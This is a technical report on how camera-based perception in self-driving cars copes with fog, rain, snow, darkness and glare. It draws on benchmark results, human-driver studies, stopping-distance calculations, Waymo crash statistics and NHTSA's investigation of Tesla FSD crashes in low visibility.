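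The study lists 1,661 rain photographs, but ACDC contains only 1,000 rain photographs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its counts for the other conditions are all just under 500, which fits the number of ACDC photographs with public labels for each condition.

All five detectors did worst at night, with losses from 50% for Faster R-CNN to 63% for DETR. Averaged over the four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%. Pettersen and Zhu, using artificial weather, also found that Faster R-CNN withstands bad conditions better than YOLO detectors do. But YOLO11m started from a higher score and still beat Faster R-CNN in all four conditions. An engineer choosing between them should compare their scores in conditions such as fog rather than their losses from clear weather.

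### Whether a detector knows when it is wrong

A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and a planner could react more cautiously to a box with a confidence of 0.3 than to one with 0.9. This works only if the confidence matches the accuracy, so that about 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The scoring program sorts the boxes into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

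ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of boxes in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, and 60 are correct. It draws another 100 with an average confidence of 0.3, and 30 are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

The detectors in the 2026 study differed widely on this measure. The three YOLO detectors' errors never exceeded 0.022, and YOLO11m's was slightly lower at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021). Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. DETR may simply have been poorly trained, since its mAP was only 0.28 even in clear weather.

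The YOLO detectors' confidence remains reliable in bad weather, as Mahin and colleagues conclude, but only for the boxes the detectors draw. YOLO11m lost half of its average score at night without any rise in calibration error, which is measured only on those boxes. A pedestrian the detector misses has no box and no confidence value, so the miss adds nothing to the error.

Many low-confidence boxes can also hide overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.02, all wrong, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right. The high-confidence boxes are badly overconfident, but the calibration error is only 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.038. A low calibration error helps a planner weigh one box against another, but the car still needs degradation detection to recognize when it is missing things.

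### A large pretrained network in the same weather

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch, got much better results in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* with a segmentation network that had also seen no bad weather in its driving data. The network, REIN, adds small trainable modules to a large frozen model that has already learned from a huge and varied collection of images. The researchers trained REIN on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear views. They also tried adding three kinds of bad-weather training image. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs, averaged over ten repetitions.

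| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| Simple image edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Image edits and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

In the first row, rain makes no difference to the result, snow lowers it by less than 2 points, and fog appears to raise it by 5. The only large drop is in darkness, at 21 points. The 2026 detector study also found fog the mildest condition and night by far the worst, even though it used different networks for a different task.

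### Why fog scores so well

The most likely reason is that the foggy scenes were easier, as in Bijelic and colleagues' recordings. A detector that Bosch trained on every condition scored 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather. Shapiro and colleagues found that ACDC's clear photographs contain smaller objects on average, and more objects from the classes that are hard to detect. They offer this as an explanation for the detection scores only, but the same differences could also affect the segmentation scores.

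Part of that difference may come from the labelling. On a clear day an annotator can see and label a car 200 metres away, and the detector then has to find it. In fog nobody can see that car, so it is not labelled and the test does not include it.

Segmentation scores also give more weight to nearby objects. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps 68% of its normal contrast, according to the haze equation, while an object 100 metres away keeps only 14%. The near object also covers 25 times as many pixels as one of the same size at 100 metres, so a network can label the road, the nearest cars and the buildings correctly, miss everything in the distance and still get a high score.

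We also don't know how thick the fog was. Sakaridis and colleagues chose stretches where it was clearly present, but the benchmark sorts photographs by type of weather, not visibility. We therefore can't infer from a good average on ACDC's fog photographs how well a network would do when visibility is 50 metres. Bijelic and colleagues did score light and dense fog separately.

Small samples add noise to the scores, since the validation set has only 100 foggy photographs and rare classes count as much as common ones. A network called HRNet scored 40.9 for buses in rain when Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on rain alone, and 86.2 when they trained it on all four conditions. With 19 classes, that change alone moves the mIoU by 2.4 points, more than many of the improvements that researchers report.

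The best reason to distrust the average score in fog is that scores for people were lowest there. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+ for each condition and tested it in the same condition. The average over all classes was 68.7 in fog and 59.2 at night, but the score for people alone was 53.5 in fog, 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. They attribute the low score for people in fog to the loss of contrast combined with the small size of distant people in the image. Scores for bicycles and riders were also lowest in fog.

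In daylight rain and snow, a modern network trained only on clear-weather driving photographs can label most of the scene about as well as it does in good weather. These results weaken the claim that learned perception fails in bad weather generally. They better support the narrower claim that cameras have trouble with small, distant people in fog and with almost everything in the dark. Darkness is a separate condition from weather, though much bad weather happens at night.

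### Single frames and real driving

ACDC's labelled photographs are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so a tracker can't follow a pedestrian from one to the next. In the 2026 study, Faster R-CNN found 39% of the labelled people at night. If its misses were independent between frames, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.61¹⁰, or less than 1%. If the same darkness hid the same people in every frame, the detector would miss 61% of them for as long as the conditions lasted. The true figure must lie between these two, but it can't be determined from single frames.

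The photographs also come from one camera, with no lidar or radar, so ACDC tests only one input to a self-driving car's perception. It's a closer match for a car that relies on cameras alone, although such cars have several cameras and use video.

The scoring ignores objects outside the 19 classes, such as a fallen branch, a deer or a mattress in the road, which all receive a fall-back label. The scores also don't depend on what a car would have done. Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement lowers the score as much as missing one of the same size in the image who is about to step off the kerb.

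### Training on real and artificial bad weather

The most direct remedy is to train on real bad-weather photographs. The gains were large for older networks. DeepLabv2 scored 38.0 on ACDC's bad conditions after training on Cityscapes alone. Versions trained on 100, 200 and all 1,600 labelled ACDC photographs scored 47.1, 49.3 and 55.3. At 3.3 hours per photograph, the first 100 labels took about 330 hours and came with a gain of 9 points, while the remaining 1,500 took nearly 5,000 hours and added another 8.

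REIN, which started with much higher scores, gained 2 points in fog, 4 in rain, 4 at night and between 5 and 6 in snow. Training on bad weather doesn't have to make a network worse on clear days. After training on Cityscapes and ACDC together, HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, at least as high as separate networks trained on each dataset.

Snowy photographs improved Bosch's detector in fog more than foggy ones did. When Bosch added a single condition to the detector's clear-weather training, the fog score rose to 51.4 with snowy photographs but only to 44.6 with foggy ones. One possible reason is that the foggy photographs contain fewer objects to learn from.

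Engineers can avoid labelling new bad-weather images by adding artificial weather, such as fog, to clear photographs that already have labels. A simple way to do this is to edit the image. For fog, Bosch removed 40% of the colour, shifted the rest towards blue and added 2,000 blurred, half-transparent blobs.

The more demanding method uses several programs in sequence. Shapiro and colleagues ran traffic scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replayed them in different weather with every car and pedestrian in the same place. An image generator made the simulated pictures more realistic, and the researchers blended the original pictures back in wherever the generator had added or distorted something. They then trained a second network on the matched pairs to turn clear images into foggy, rainy or dark ones, and applied it to real clear photographs, whose labels remained valid after the change.

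The full pipeline raised REIN's overall score from 75.1 to 76.5, but the table shows that most of the advantage over simple edits came in clear weather. Simple edits alone did slightly better in rain and at night, and the two were level in fog and snow. In object detection, the best artificial images beat simple edits by 0.6 points across the bad conditions, and real photographs beat them by 5.8. Artificial weather is worth using if nothing else is available, but on this evidence it provides only a small part of the benefit of real photographs.

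### Learning from unlabelled images

Bad-weather recordings are much cheaper without labels. In domain adaptation, engineers train a network on labelled clear-weather photographs and unlabelled bad-weather ones together. Some methods train the network to represent both kinds of photograph similarly. Others use self-training, in which the network labels the bad-weather photographs and then trains on the labels with the highest confidence scores.

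The early methods mostly failed on ACDC. Their designers had developed them to transfer from computer-game images to real photographs, and AdaptSegNet, one of the best known, reduced DeepLabv2's score from 38.0 to 33.4. Later methods worked much better. MIC, a self-training method, raised the SegFormer-based network from 56.8 to 70.4. The basic network reached only 67.8 when Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on ACDC's labels, so for this kind of network a good training method helped more than the 5,000 hours of annotation.

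Another option is to estimate the haze in an image and subtract it before the perception network receives the image. According to Shapiro and colleagues, this extra step delays the car's reaction and often fails when several kinds of weather occur together.

The biggest improvement came from large pretrained models. REIN scored 77.6 on ACDC's bad-weather test photographs, and VLTSeg, which starts from a model trained on images and text, scored 77.9. Neither was trained on photographs from ACDC's bad conditions. Both scored about 21 points higher than the SegFormer-based network trained on Cityscapes, although they differ from it in other ways too. However, these models have around 300 million parameters, and a car has to run them fast enough to brake in time.

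The best scores are now close together. In the extended ACDC paper of 2026, ViT-Adapter leads the networks trained on bad-weather labels with 78.4. Bosch's version of REIN reached 78.6 with artificial weather and no labelled bad-weather photographs, although the researchers used 20 unlabelled frames per condition to match the colours. The highest score in their comparison, from July 2025, is SoMA's 78.8. Differences of a few tenths are too small to rank these methods, given how much a single rare class can move the average. ViT-Adapter scores 85.2 on the fair-weather Cityscapes set, so some gap remains, but the two sets also differ in camera and streets.

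### Networks that keep learning on the road

All of these remedies produce a network that stays fixed once it is in the car. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, review methods that keep updating the network while it is in use. The network receives a stream of unlabelled images and adjusts itself to each batch, often by treating its own predictions as correct labels or by increasing its confidence in them. It usually gets only one pass over each batch, has no access to its original training data, and gets no signal when the weather changes.

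This could help a car that drives from sunshine into fog that its developers never recorded. But the network cannot check its own labels. If it labels snow-covered pavement as road, it may train on that mistake, then make it more often and with higher confidence. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation. The other main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network adapts so far to the fog that it loses abilities it had before. Keeping some of the original parameters, or restoring them from time to time, can counter this, but the network then adapts less.

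Forgetting is a particular problem for safety assessors. Maharana and colleagues point out that the network may lose the general ability its developers confirmed before releasing it. Two cars that left the factory with the same network could have different networks after a winter in different towns, and a test of the original network would then be weaker evidence about either car.

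## How human drivers fare in the same weather

Bad weather makes people worse drivers too, and whether learned perception is less reliable than a human driver depends on how much worse they get. The benchmarks described so far include no human scores. Most of the evidence about people comes from crash statistics and driving simulators.

### Weather in the American crash statistics

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, about 745,000 crashes a year in the United States happened in bad weather between 2019 and 2023, or 12% of all crashes. These crashes killed about 3,800 people a year, or 9% of all road deaths. The agency counts every crash that happened in rain, snow, fog or severe crosswinds, whether or not the weather caused it.

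| Weather | Crashes a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 574,000 | 2,810 | 4.9 |
| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | 132,000 | 407 | 3.1 |
| Fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow | 33,000 | 488 | 14.8 |
| Severe crosswinds | 6,000 | 65 | 11.1 |

The agency's own table has 219,942 crashes for snow and freezing rain, but its total and its percentages both imply about 132,000.

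In all other weather, about 7 people died per thousand crashes, so crashes in rain and snow are less deadly than usual. The most likely reason is that drivers slow down. Speeds on main roads with traffic lights drop by 10 to 25% on wet pavement and by 30 to 40% on snow or slush.

Few crashes happen in fog and similar conditions, but they are about twice as deadly as other crashes. Low visibility reduces freeway speeds by only 10 to 12%. If a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds slows from 100 to 88 km/h on a dry road, the stopping distance falls from 98 metres to 80, which is still too long if a stationary truck comes into view 60 metres ahead.

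An earlier version of the Federal Highway Administration's page *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?* attributed 22% of crashes and 5,897 deaths a year to weather from 2005 to 2014. That count also included crashes on slick pavement after the rain or snow had stopped, so the drop from 22% to 12% doesn't show that people have become better at driving in bad weather.

These figures also don't give the risk per mile, which depends on how much driving people do in bad weather. If 6% of all miles are driven in bad weather, its 12% share of crashes makes each mile about 2.1 times as risky as a mile in other weather. At 10% of miles, the risk is only 1.2 times as high, and at 12% there is no added risk. The share of miles is hard to measure because people cancel trips in bad weather, and traffic on main roads can fall by 15 to 30%. *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* (Culham,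 2012) puts the risk of an accident in fog at twice the normal level but cites no source.

Even an accurate figure for human drivers' crash risk per mile in bad weather would reflect how well they see, how much they slow down, and who stays at home. It would be the right standard for a whole self-driving car, but only indirect evidence about human perception.

### Whether drivers speed up in fog

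One popular explanation for crashes in fog is that drivers don't realise how fast they are going. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, found evidence for this with a simulated view from a moving car. The Independent reported that people judged the landscape to be moving more slowly in misty and foggy scenes than in clear ones. When asked to drive a simulated car at set speeds along a winding road, they went faster as the view changed from clear to misty to foggy.

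However, the simulated fog was unrealistic because it reduced the contrast of everything in the scene equally, much as a misted windscreen does. Real fog barely affects the view of the road just in front of the car but hides whatever is further away, as the haze equation predicts.

*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) compared the two kinds of haze in a simulator whose screen filled almost the whole field of view. Both kinds had the same overall contrast and differed only in how it was distributed over the scene. Ten experienced drivers practised holding 40, 60 and 90 km/h in clear conditions, then tried to reproduce those speeds without a speedometer. The table gives their average speed across the three targets, in km/h.

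| | Clear | Moderate haze | Severe haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fog | 85.1 | 77.3 | 70.9 |
| Uniform haze | 85.1 | 93.6 | 101.3 |

Uniform haze made the drivers speed up, as Snowden and colleagues had found, but realistic fog made them slow down. Twelve other drivers watched pairs of short scenes and picked the faster one. A scene in moderate realistic fog at 55 km/h looked as fast to them as a clear scene at 65 km/h.

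Pretto and colleagues also created an artificial "anti-fog", which hid the road nearby and left the distance clear. Drivers averaged 68 km/h in clear conditions and 104 km/h in anti-fog. The researchers explain this by saying that fog hides the distant road in the centre of the driver's view but leaves the nearby road visible at the edges, where it rushes past. Culham considers this plausible but points out that the visual system might instead respond to distance, or to the difference between the upper and lower parts of the view. Sudkamp, Korec and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario*, accept that drivers underestimate their speed in uniform haze and overestimate it when the haze thickens with distance.

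The later experiment is the better guide to real fog, but it doesn't show that people drive safely in it. Visibility in the severe fog was 10 metres, and a car at 71 km/h needs about 58 metres to stop on a dry road. The simulated road was also empty, and the drivers were trying to match a target speed rather than choose a safe one. They weren't very accurate even in clear conditions, where they averaged 85 km/h when the target averaged 63 km/h.

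Traffic measurements suggest that drivers slow down late in fog. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) describes an experiment on the M4 motorway in Britain, in daytime fogs with visibility down to 150 metres. Average speeds hardly changed until visibility became fairly short. This may be reasonable on a dry road, where a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds can stop from 110 km/h in about 114 metres, but the same driver needs about 165 metres on a wet road.

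A self-driving car measures its own speed and isn't subject to these illusions. It can calculate how fast it can safely go, provided it knows how far ahead it can detect things.

### Stopping within the visible distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance.

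Suppose a driver on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 sees a pedestrian 60 metres away and reacts in 1.5 seconds. The driver can stop in time from about 60 km/h, covering 25 metres before starting to brake and another 35 while braking. A self-driving car that also detects the pedestrian at 60 metres but reacts in 0.5 seconds can stop from about 71 km/h. If it doesn't detect her until she is 40 metres away, it can stop only from about 57 km/h, so it has to drive more slowly than the human.

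At 60 km/h, a machine that detects a pedestrian at 43 metres does as well as a human driver who detects her at 60 metres, because the machine reacts a second sooner. A machine with worse perception can therefore match a human driver, as long as it reacts that quickly. If its software needs another half second to confirm that the pedestrian is real, it has to detect her at 52 metres.

Fog can eliminate this advantage. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, a car relying only on 2019-generation lidar would detect her at about half that distance. On the same wet road, it could stop in time only if it were travelling at 49 km/h or less.

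The human limit of 60 km/h assumes an alert driver who chooses a suitable speed. If the driver is doing 80 km/h and brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian at 61 km/h. A self-driving car that drives cautiously can be safer than that driver even if its sensors detect less.

### People and networks looking at the same images

Experiments can test whether machines do see less than people by giving both the same degraded images. In an early example, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed photographs of everyday objects to people, for a fifth of a second, and to three image-recognition networks. They distorted the photographs in twelve ways, including noise, blur and low contrast. People did better than the networks on most distortions. Networks trained on a particular distortion did better than people on it, but this training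 hardly helped with others. For example, training on one kind of random speckle didn't prepare a network for another kind.

By 2021 the gap had narrowed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with a much larger set of networks, some trained on up to a billion images. The best networks beat people on most of the distorted image sets but still made different mistakes than people did.

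These results are strong evidence that people don't always recognise degraded images better than machines do. They are also consistent with the high scores of large pretrained networks on ACDC.

These experiments don't settle how people and self-driving cars compare in bad weather. The task was to name the one main object in a photograph, whereas a driver has to notice a small pedestrian at the edge of a busy street. The low-contrast images also had equally low contrast everywhere, the same flaw as in the early fog simulations. And each image was shown for only a fifth of a second, too short for people to move their eyes and look again, as drivers do all the time.

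A better experiment would show drivers and detectors the same video of foggy or rainy roads and record the distance at which each first detected each pedestrian. It would also count false alarms, because a driver or detector could catch every pedestrian by reacting to every shadow. Researchers could use the resulting distances directly in the stopping formula.

### Crashes in rain and at dusk

Crash records cover whole cars on real roads, so they avoid the problem of designing a realistic test. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared the circumstances of 548 Level 4 vehicle crashes in California with those of human-driven vehicle crashes. They matched each Level 4 crash with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place or a similar one nearby, on the same type of road, and also controlled for the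 day of the week and time of day.

| Condition | Odds ratio, Level 4 against human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the first row as showing that self-driving vehicles are less likely to crash in rain than human-driven ones, and the second as showing that they are more likely to crash at dawn and dusk. They suggest that radar helps in rain, and that shadows and reflections interfere with the sensors when the sun is low.

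The method doesn't support conclusions about risk, however, because it compares crashes only with other crashes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 human crashes happened in rain, which is 10 rainy crashes for every 90 dry ones. With an odds ratio of 0.34, about 4 out of 100 Level 4 crashes would have happened in rain. The cars may be safer than human drivers in rain, or companies may have kept them off the road in wet weather. A fleet that had the same crash rate as human drivers in every condition, but did only a third as much of its driving in rain, would produce nearly the same ratio.

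The same applies to dawn and dusk, where the result is also fragile. Before matching, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes. Matching crashes by time of day also removes most of the natural difference in light, leaving mainly the effect of the season. Some of the remaining difference may come from how companies and police officers fill in their forms. The result is a reason to test these cars in low sun, but weak evidence that they crash five times as often in it.

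In the unmatched figures, 11% of automated vehicles' crashes happened in rain, against 5% of human drivers' crashes. This also seems to point the other way, but nearly half of those automated vehicles had only driver assistance. Their share of crashes in rain was 13.65 higher than that of Level 4 vehicles, apparently in percentage points. If so, about 4.5% of the Level 4 vehicles' crashes happened in rain, which is close to the human figure.

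The Level 4 records also include crashes in which a test driver was in control. A person was driving the Level 4 car in 72% of the crashes in which it hit another vehicle from behind.

Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers isn't yet viable because the two groups drive such different amounts. They also cite a claim that people may see only about 10 metres in fog or rain, while radar detects objects more than 150 metres away. The 10-metre figure can apply only to extraordinarily thick fog.

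### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% for crashes that injure pedestrians.

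The human rate is an estimate because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo starts from police reports and assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction increases Waymo's advantage but doesn't account for all of it. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

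A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study itself, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

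Both comparisons have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars in the IIHS study didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars often drove empty, too, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists in the same form (Sataua, 2026).

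The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is a sensible benchmark for what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a low one for comparing how well robotaxis and people see. Waymo has tested its collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The "competent human driver" in the UN rules is equally hard to identify in crash statistics.

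### Why the average doesn't answer the weather question

Waymo doesn't adjust its human benchmark for weather. It argues that using the same locations accounts for many differences in driving conditions. That is reasonable for climate, since its cars and human drivers have the same rainy season. But they may not drive in the same storms, because people cancel some trips in bad weather and Waymo suspends its service in some storms. The company also acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, while nearly 70% of Americans live in snowy regions, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

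Waymo's low overall crash rate could hide a poor record in rain. Suppose that 5% of its miles were in rain and that its cars had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in those conditions, the same as the human average. With a rate of 0.51 in other weather, their overall rate would still be 0.67, which is 82% below the human average.

If all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened in that 5% of miles, its rate in rain would be 13.4 per million miles, or 3.6 times the human average. The true rate in rain is therefore between zero and 13.4, a range too wide to show whether Waymo does better or worse than the human average.

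The IIHS results by city don't isolate the effect of weather either. The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco is the foggiest of these cities, but it also has some of the densest traffic, so fog may not explain the smaller reduction. Waymo's own comparison, which adjusts for busy districts and counts only injury crashes over a longer period, shows a 90% reduction there. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one, from a small sample.

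Even a good crash rate in rain wouldn't isolate perception, because slow driving and early braking can make up for a poor detector.

### How many miles would be enough

Separating the results by weather leaves fewer miles in each group, and rare events need a lot of miles. Kalra and Paddock worked out in 2016 how many miles a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance that a fleet with the same death rate has no deaths in n miles is exp(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is better, this chance must fall to 5%:

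exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / r

"Driving to Safety" uses an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A death-free fleet with Waymo's mileage would almost have reached that total, but only for all weather combined. If 5% of its driving were in rain, the fleet would need 5.5 billion miles in total to drive 275 million in rain. It would need half as many if the human death rate per mile were twice as high in rain.

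Injury crashes are much more common, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, 0.8 million miles in rain without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet does better. A fleet that has some crashes needs more miles, but Waymo probably has plenty. If 5% of its driving was in rain, it has driven 13.6 million miles in rain. The difference over that distance would be easy to detect, because human drivers at their average rate would have had about 51 injury crashes and Waymo at its own average rate would have had 9.

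Comparing Waymo with human drivers in rain requires a breakdown of miles by weather, which is missing. Waymo could match the times and places of its own trips to weather records, but someone would have to do the same for human drivers. The public mileage figures that Waymo uses for human drivers are annual averages, which is also why it can't adjust for time of day.

Thick fog is much harder to assess. If it is present in 0.01% of driving, as in the estimate quoted earlier, Waymo has driven only about 27,000 miles in it. Human drivers would average 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so a perfect record would prove nothing. The fleet would need to drive about 8 billion miles in all weather to collect enough foggy miles to compare injury crash rates, and 2.75 trillion to compare death rates. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. Evidence about self-driving cars in thick fog will therefore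 have to come from fog chambers, test tracks and recorded scenes.

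## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Thick fog and blinding sun are too rare for crash rates to show much, so investigators have to learn from individual crashes. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has gathered information on some in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only Level 2 system that a human driver must supervise.

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. In each crash, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes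 this stage within 18 months, and it is usually the last before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. It is now a failure to detect that the system's vision has degraded and to warn the driver. A car that can't drive in fog at all could avoid the defect as now defined, provided it hands control to the driver in time.

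### The crash on Interstate 17

NHTSA's table lists one death and one injury in the nine crashes. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reported two injuries, perhaps because the table also lists two "injury incidents", which may include the fatal crash.

The fatal crash happened near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 pm local time on 27 November 2023. NHTSA dates it to 28 November, which was already the date in Universal Time. According to the police account reported by KQED, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and two people had got out of a Toyota 4Runner to help control the traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of those two people, a 71-year-old woman.

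TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that sun glare had also caused the earlier collision and that the Tesla was travelling at high speed. Carscoops reports that direct sunlight obscures the road in the Tesla's video. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona* attributes the Tesla's crash to the sun in its driver's eyes.

Human drivers had therefore already crashed in the same glare, and the person supervising the Tesla couldn't see well either. The crash is thus poor evidence that cameras cope worse with glare than people do. It is better evidence of a failure to slow down. Both the software and the driver could have slowed down without seeing what was ahead.

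Much less is public about the other eight crashes. One caused the injury, and two became known through Tesla rather than through crash reports or the press. NHTSA's summaries don't give the weather for each crash. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents, which it calls "potentially related".

### Three ways to fail in a dust cloud

Suppose a Tesla with FSD engaged drives at 110 km/h into a dust cloud where a van has stopped. The cameras may fail to pick out the van, which is a failure of perception. The software may also fail to detect that the cameras no longer cover the road ahead, so the car keeps its speed. Or it may detect the problem but warn the driver too late. Even if the cameras don't pick out the van, the car can still avoid it if the software detects the loss of visibility and warns the driver in time.

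By the stopping formula, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 114 metres to stop from 110 km/h on a dry road. At that speed the car covers 114 metres in 3.7 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the car would reach the van. If it comes only two seconds ahead, the driver can brake for just the last 15 metres and hits the van at 97 km/h. A driver who has been watching passively may need three seconds to react, in which case the warning has to come 5.2 seconds ahead, when the van is still 160 metres away.

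In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, also mentions other crashes that the agency found in Tesla's answers. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek applies this finding to all the crashes, but NHTSA's wording seems to cover only those found in Tesla's answers.

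The nine cases overrepresent late warnings, because a crash is more likely when the warning comes late. If FSD had warned a driver ten seconds before the dust cloud, there would probably have been no crash for NHTSA to review. The cases show that late warnings happen, but not that most warnings are late.

### How a car can detect that its cameras are failing

A degradation detector has to estimate whether the cameras are still good enough without knowing what they have missed. The simplest method is to measure the image. If a large share of the pixels are at maximum brightness, or a region that normally has sharp edges has none, the image is probably degraded.

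Engineers can also train a network on recordings that people have labelled as usable or obscured. Tesla appears to do this. In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA asks about two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", including the size of their training sets and how many correct and false alarms each produced.

A car can also detect poor visibility by looking for contradictions in what it perceives. Lane markings that it normally detects 80 metres ahead may suddenly end at 20, or a van that it was tracking may disappear from the road. Because a real van can't simply disappear, losing track of it is a sign that visibility has dropped. A car with radar can also look for contradictions between its radar and cameras.

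Whatever the method, engineers have to set a threshold for the alarm. Suppose the cameras are badly obscured in one minute out of every 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce 95 genuine alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 minutes, and drivers would soon ignore it. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 70 of the 100 obscured minutes.

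In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why. If most alerts were false, a quieter one would annoy drivers less. But drivers who aren't looking at the screen need the warning most, and they can easily miss a silent message.

The car can also slow down on its own. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes a drive through a heavy downpour in which the "FSD degraded" message never appeared, but the software limited the car's top speed because of poor visibility. Slowing from 110 to 60 km/h on a dry road cuts the stopping distance from 114 metres to 45, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time at both speeds.

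### Why a network can be confident when it is blinded

A network's confidence value doesn't measure how clear the image is. Many networks calculate it with a formula called softmax, which converts a raw score z for each class into a probability:

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has to divide that total among the classes its designers chose. If there is no class for "can't tell", the probability it would have received goes to the other classes. Suppose the scores for a patch of the image are 6 for empty road, 1 for vehicle and 0 for person. The probability of empty road is then 403 / (403 + 2.7 + 1), or 99%. The formula gives the same answer whether the 6 came from a sharp view of bare asphalt or from glare.

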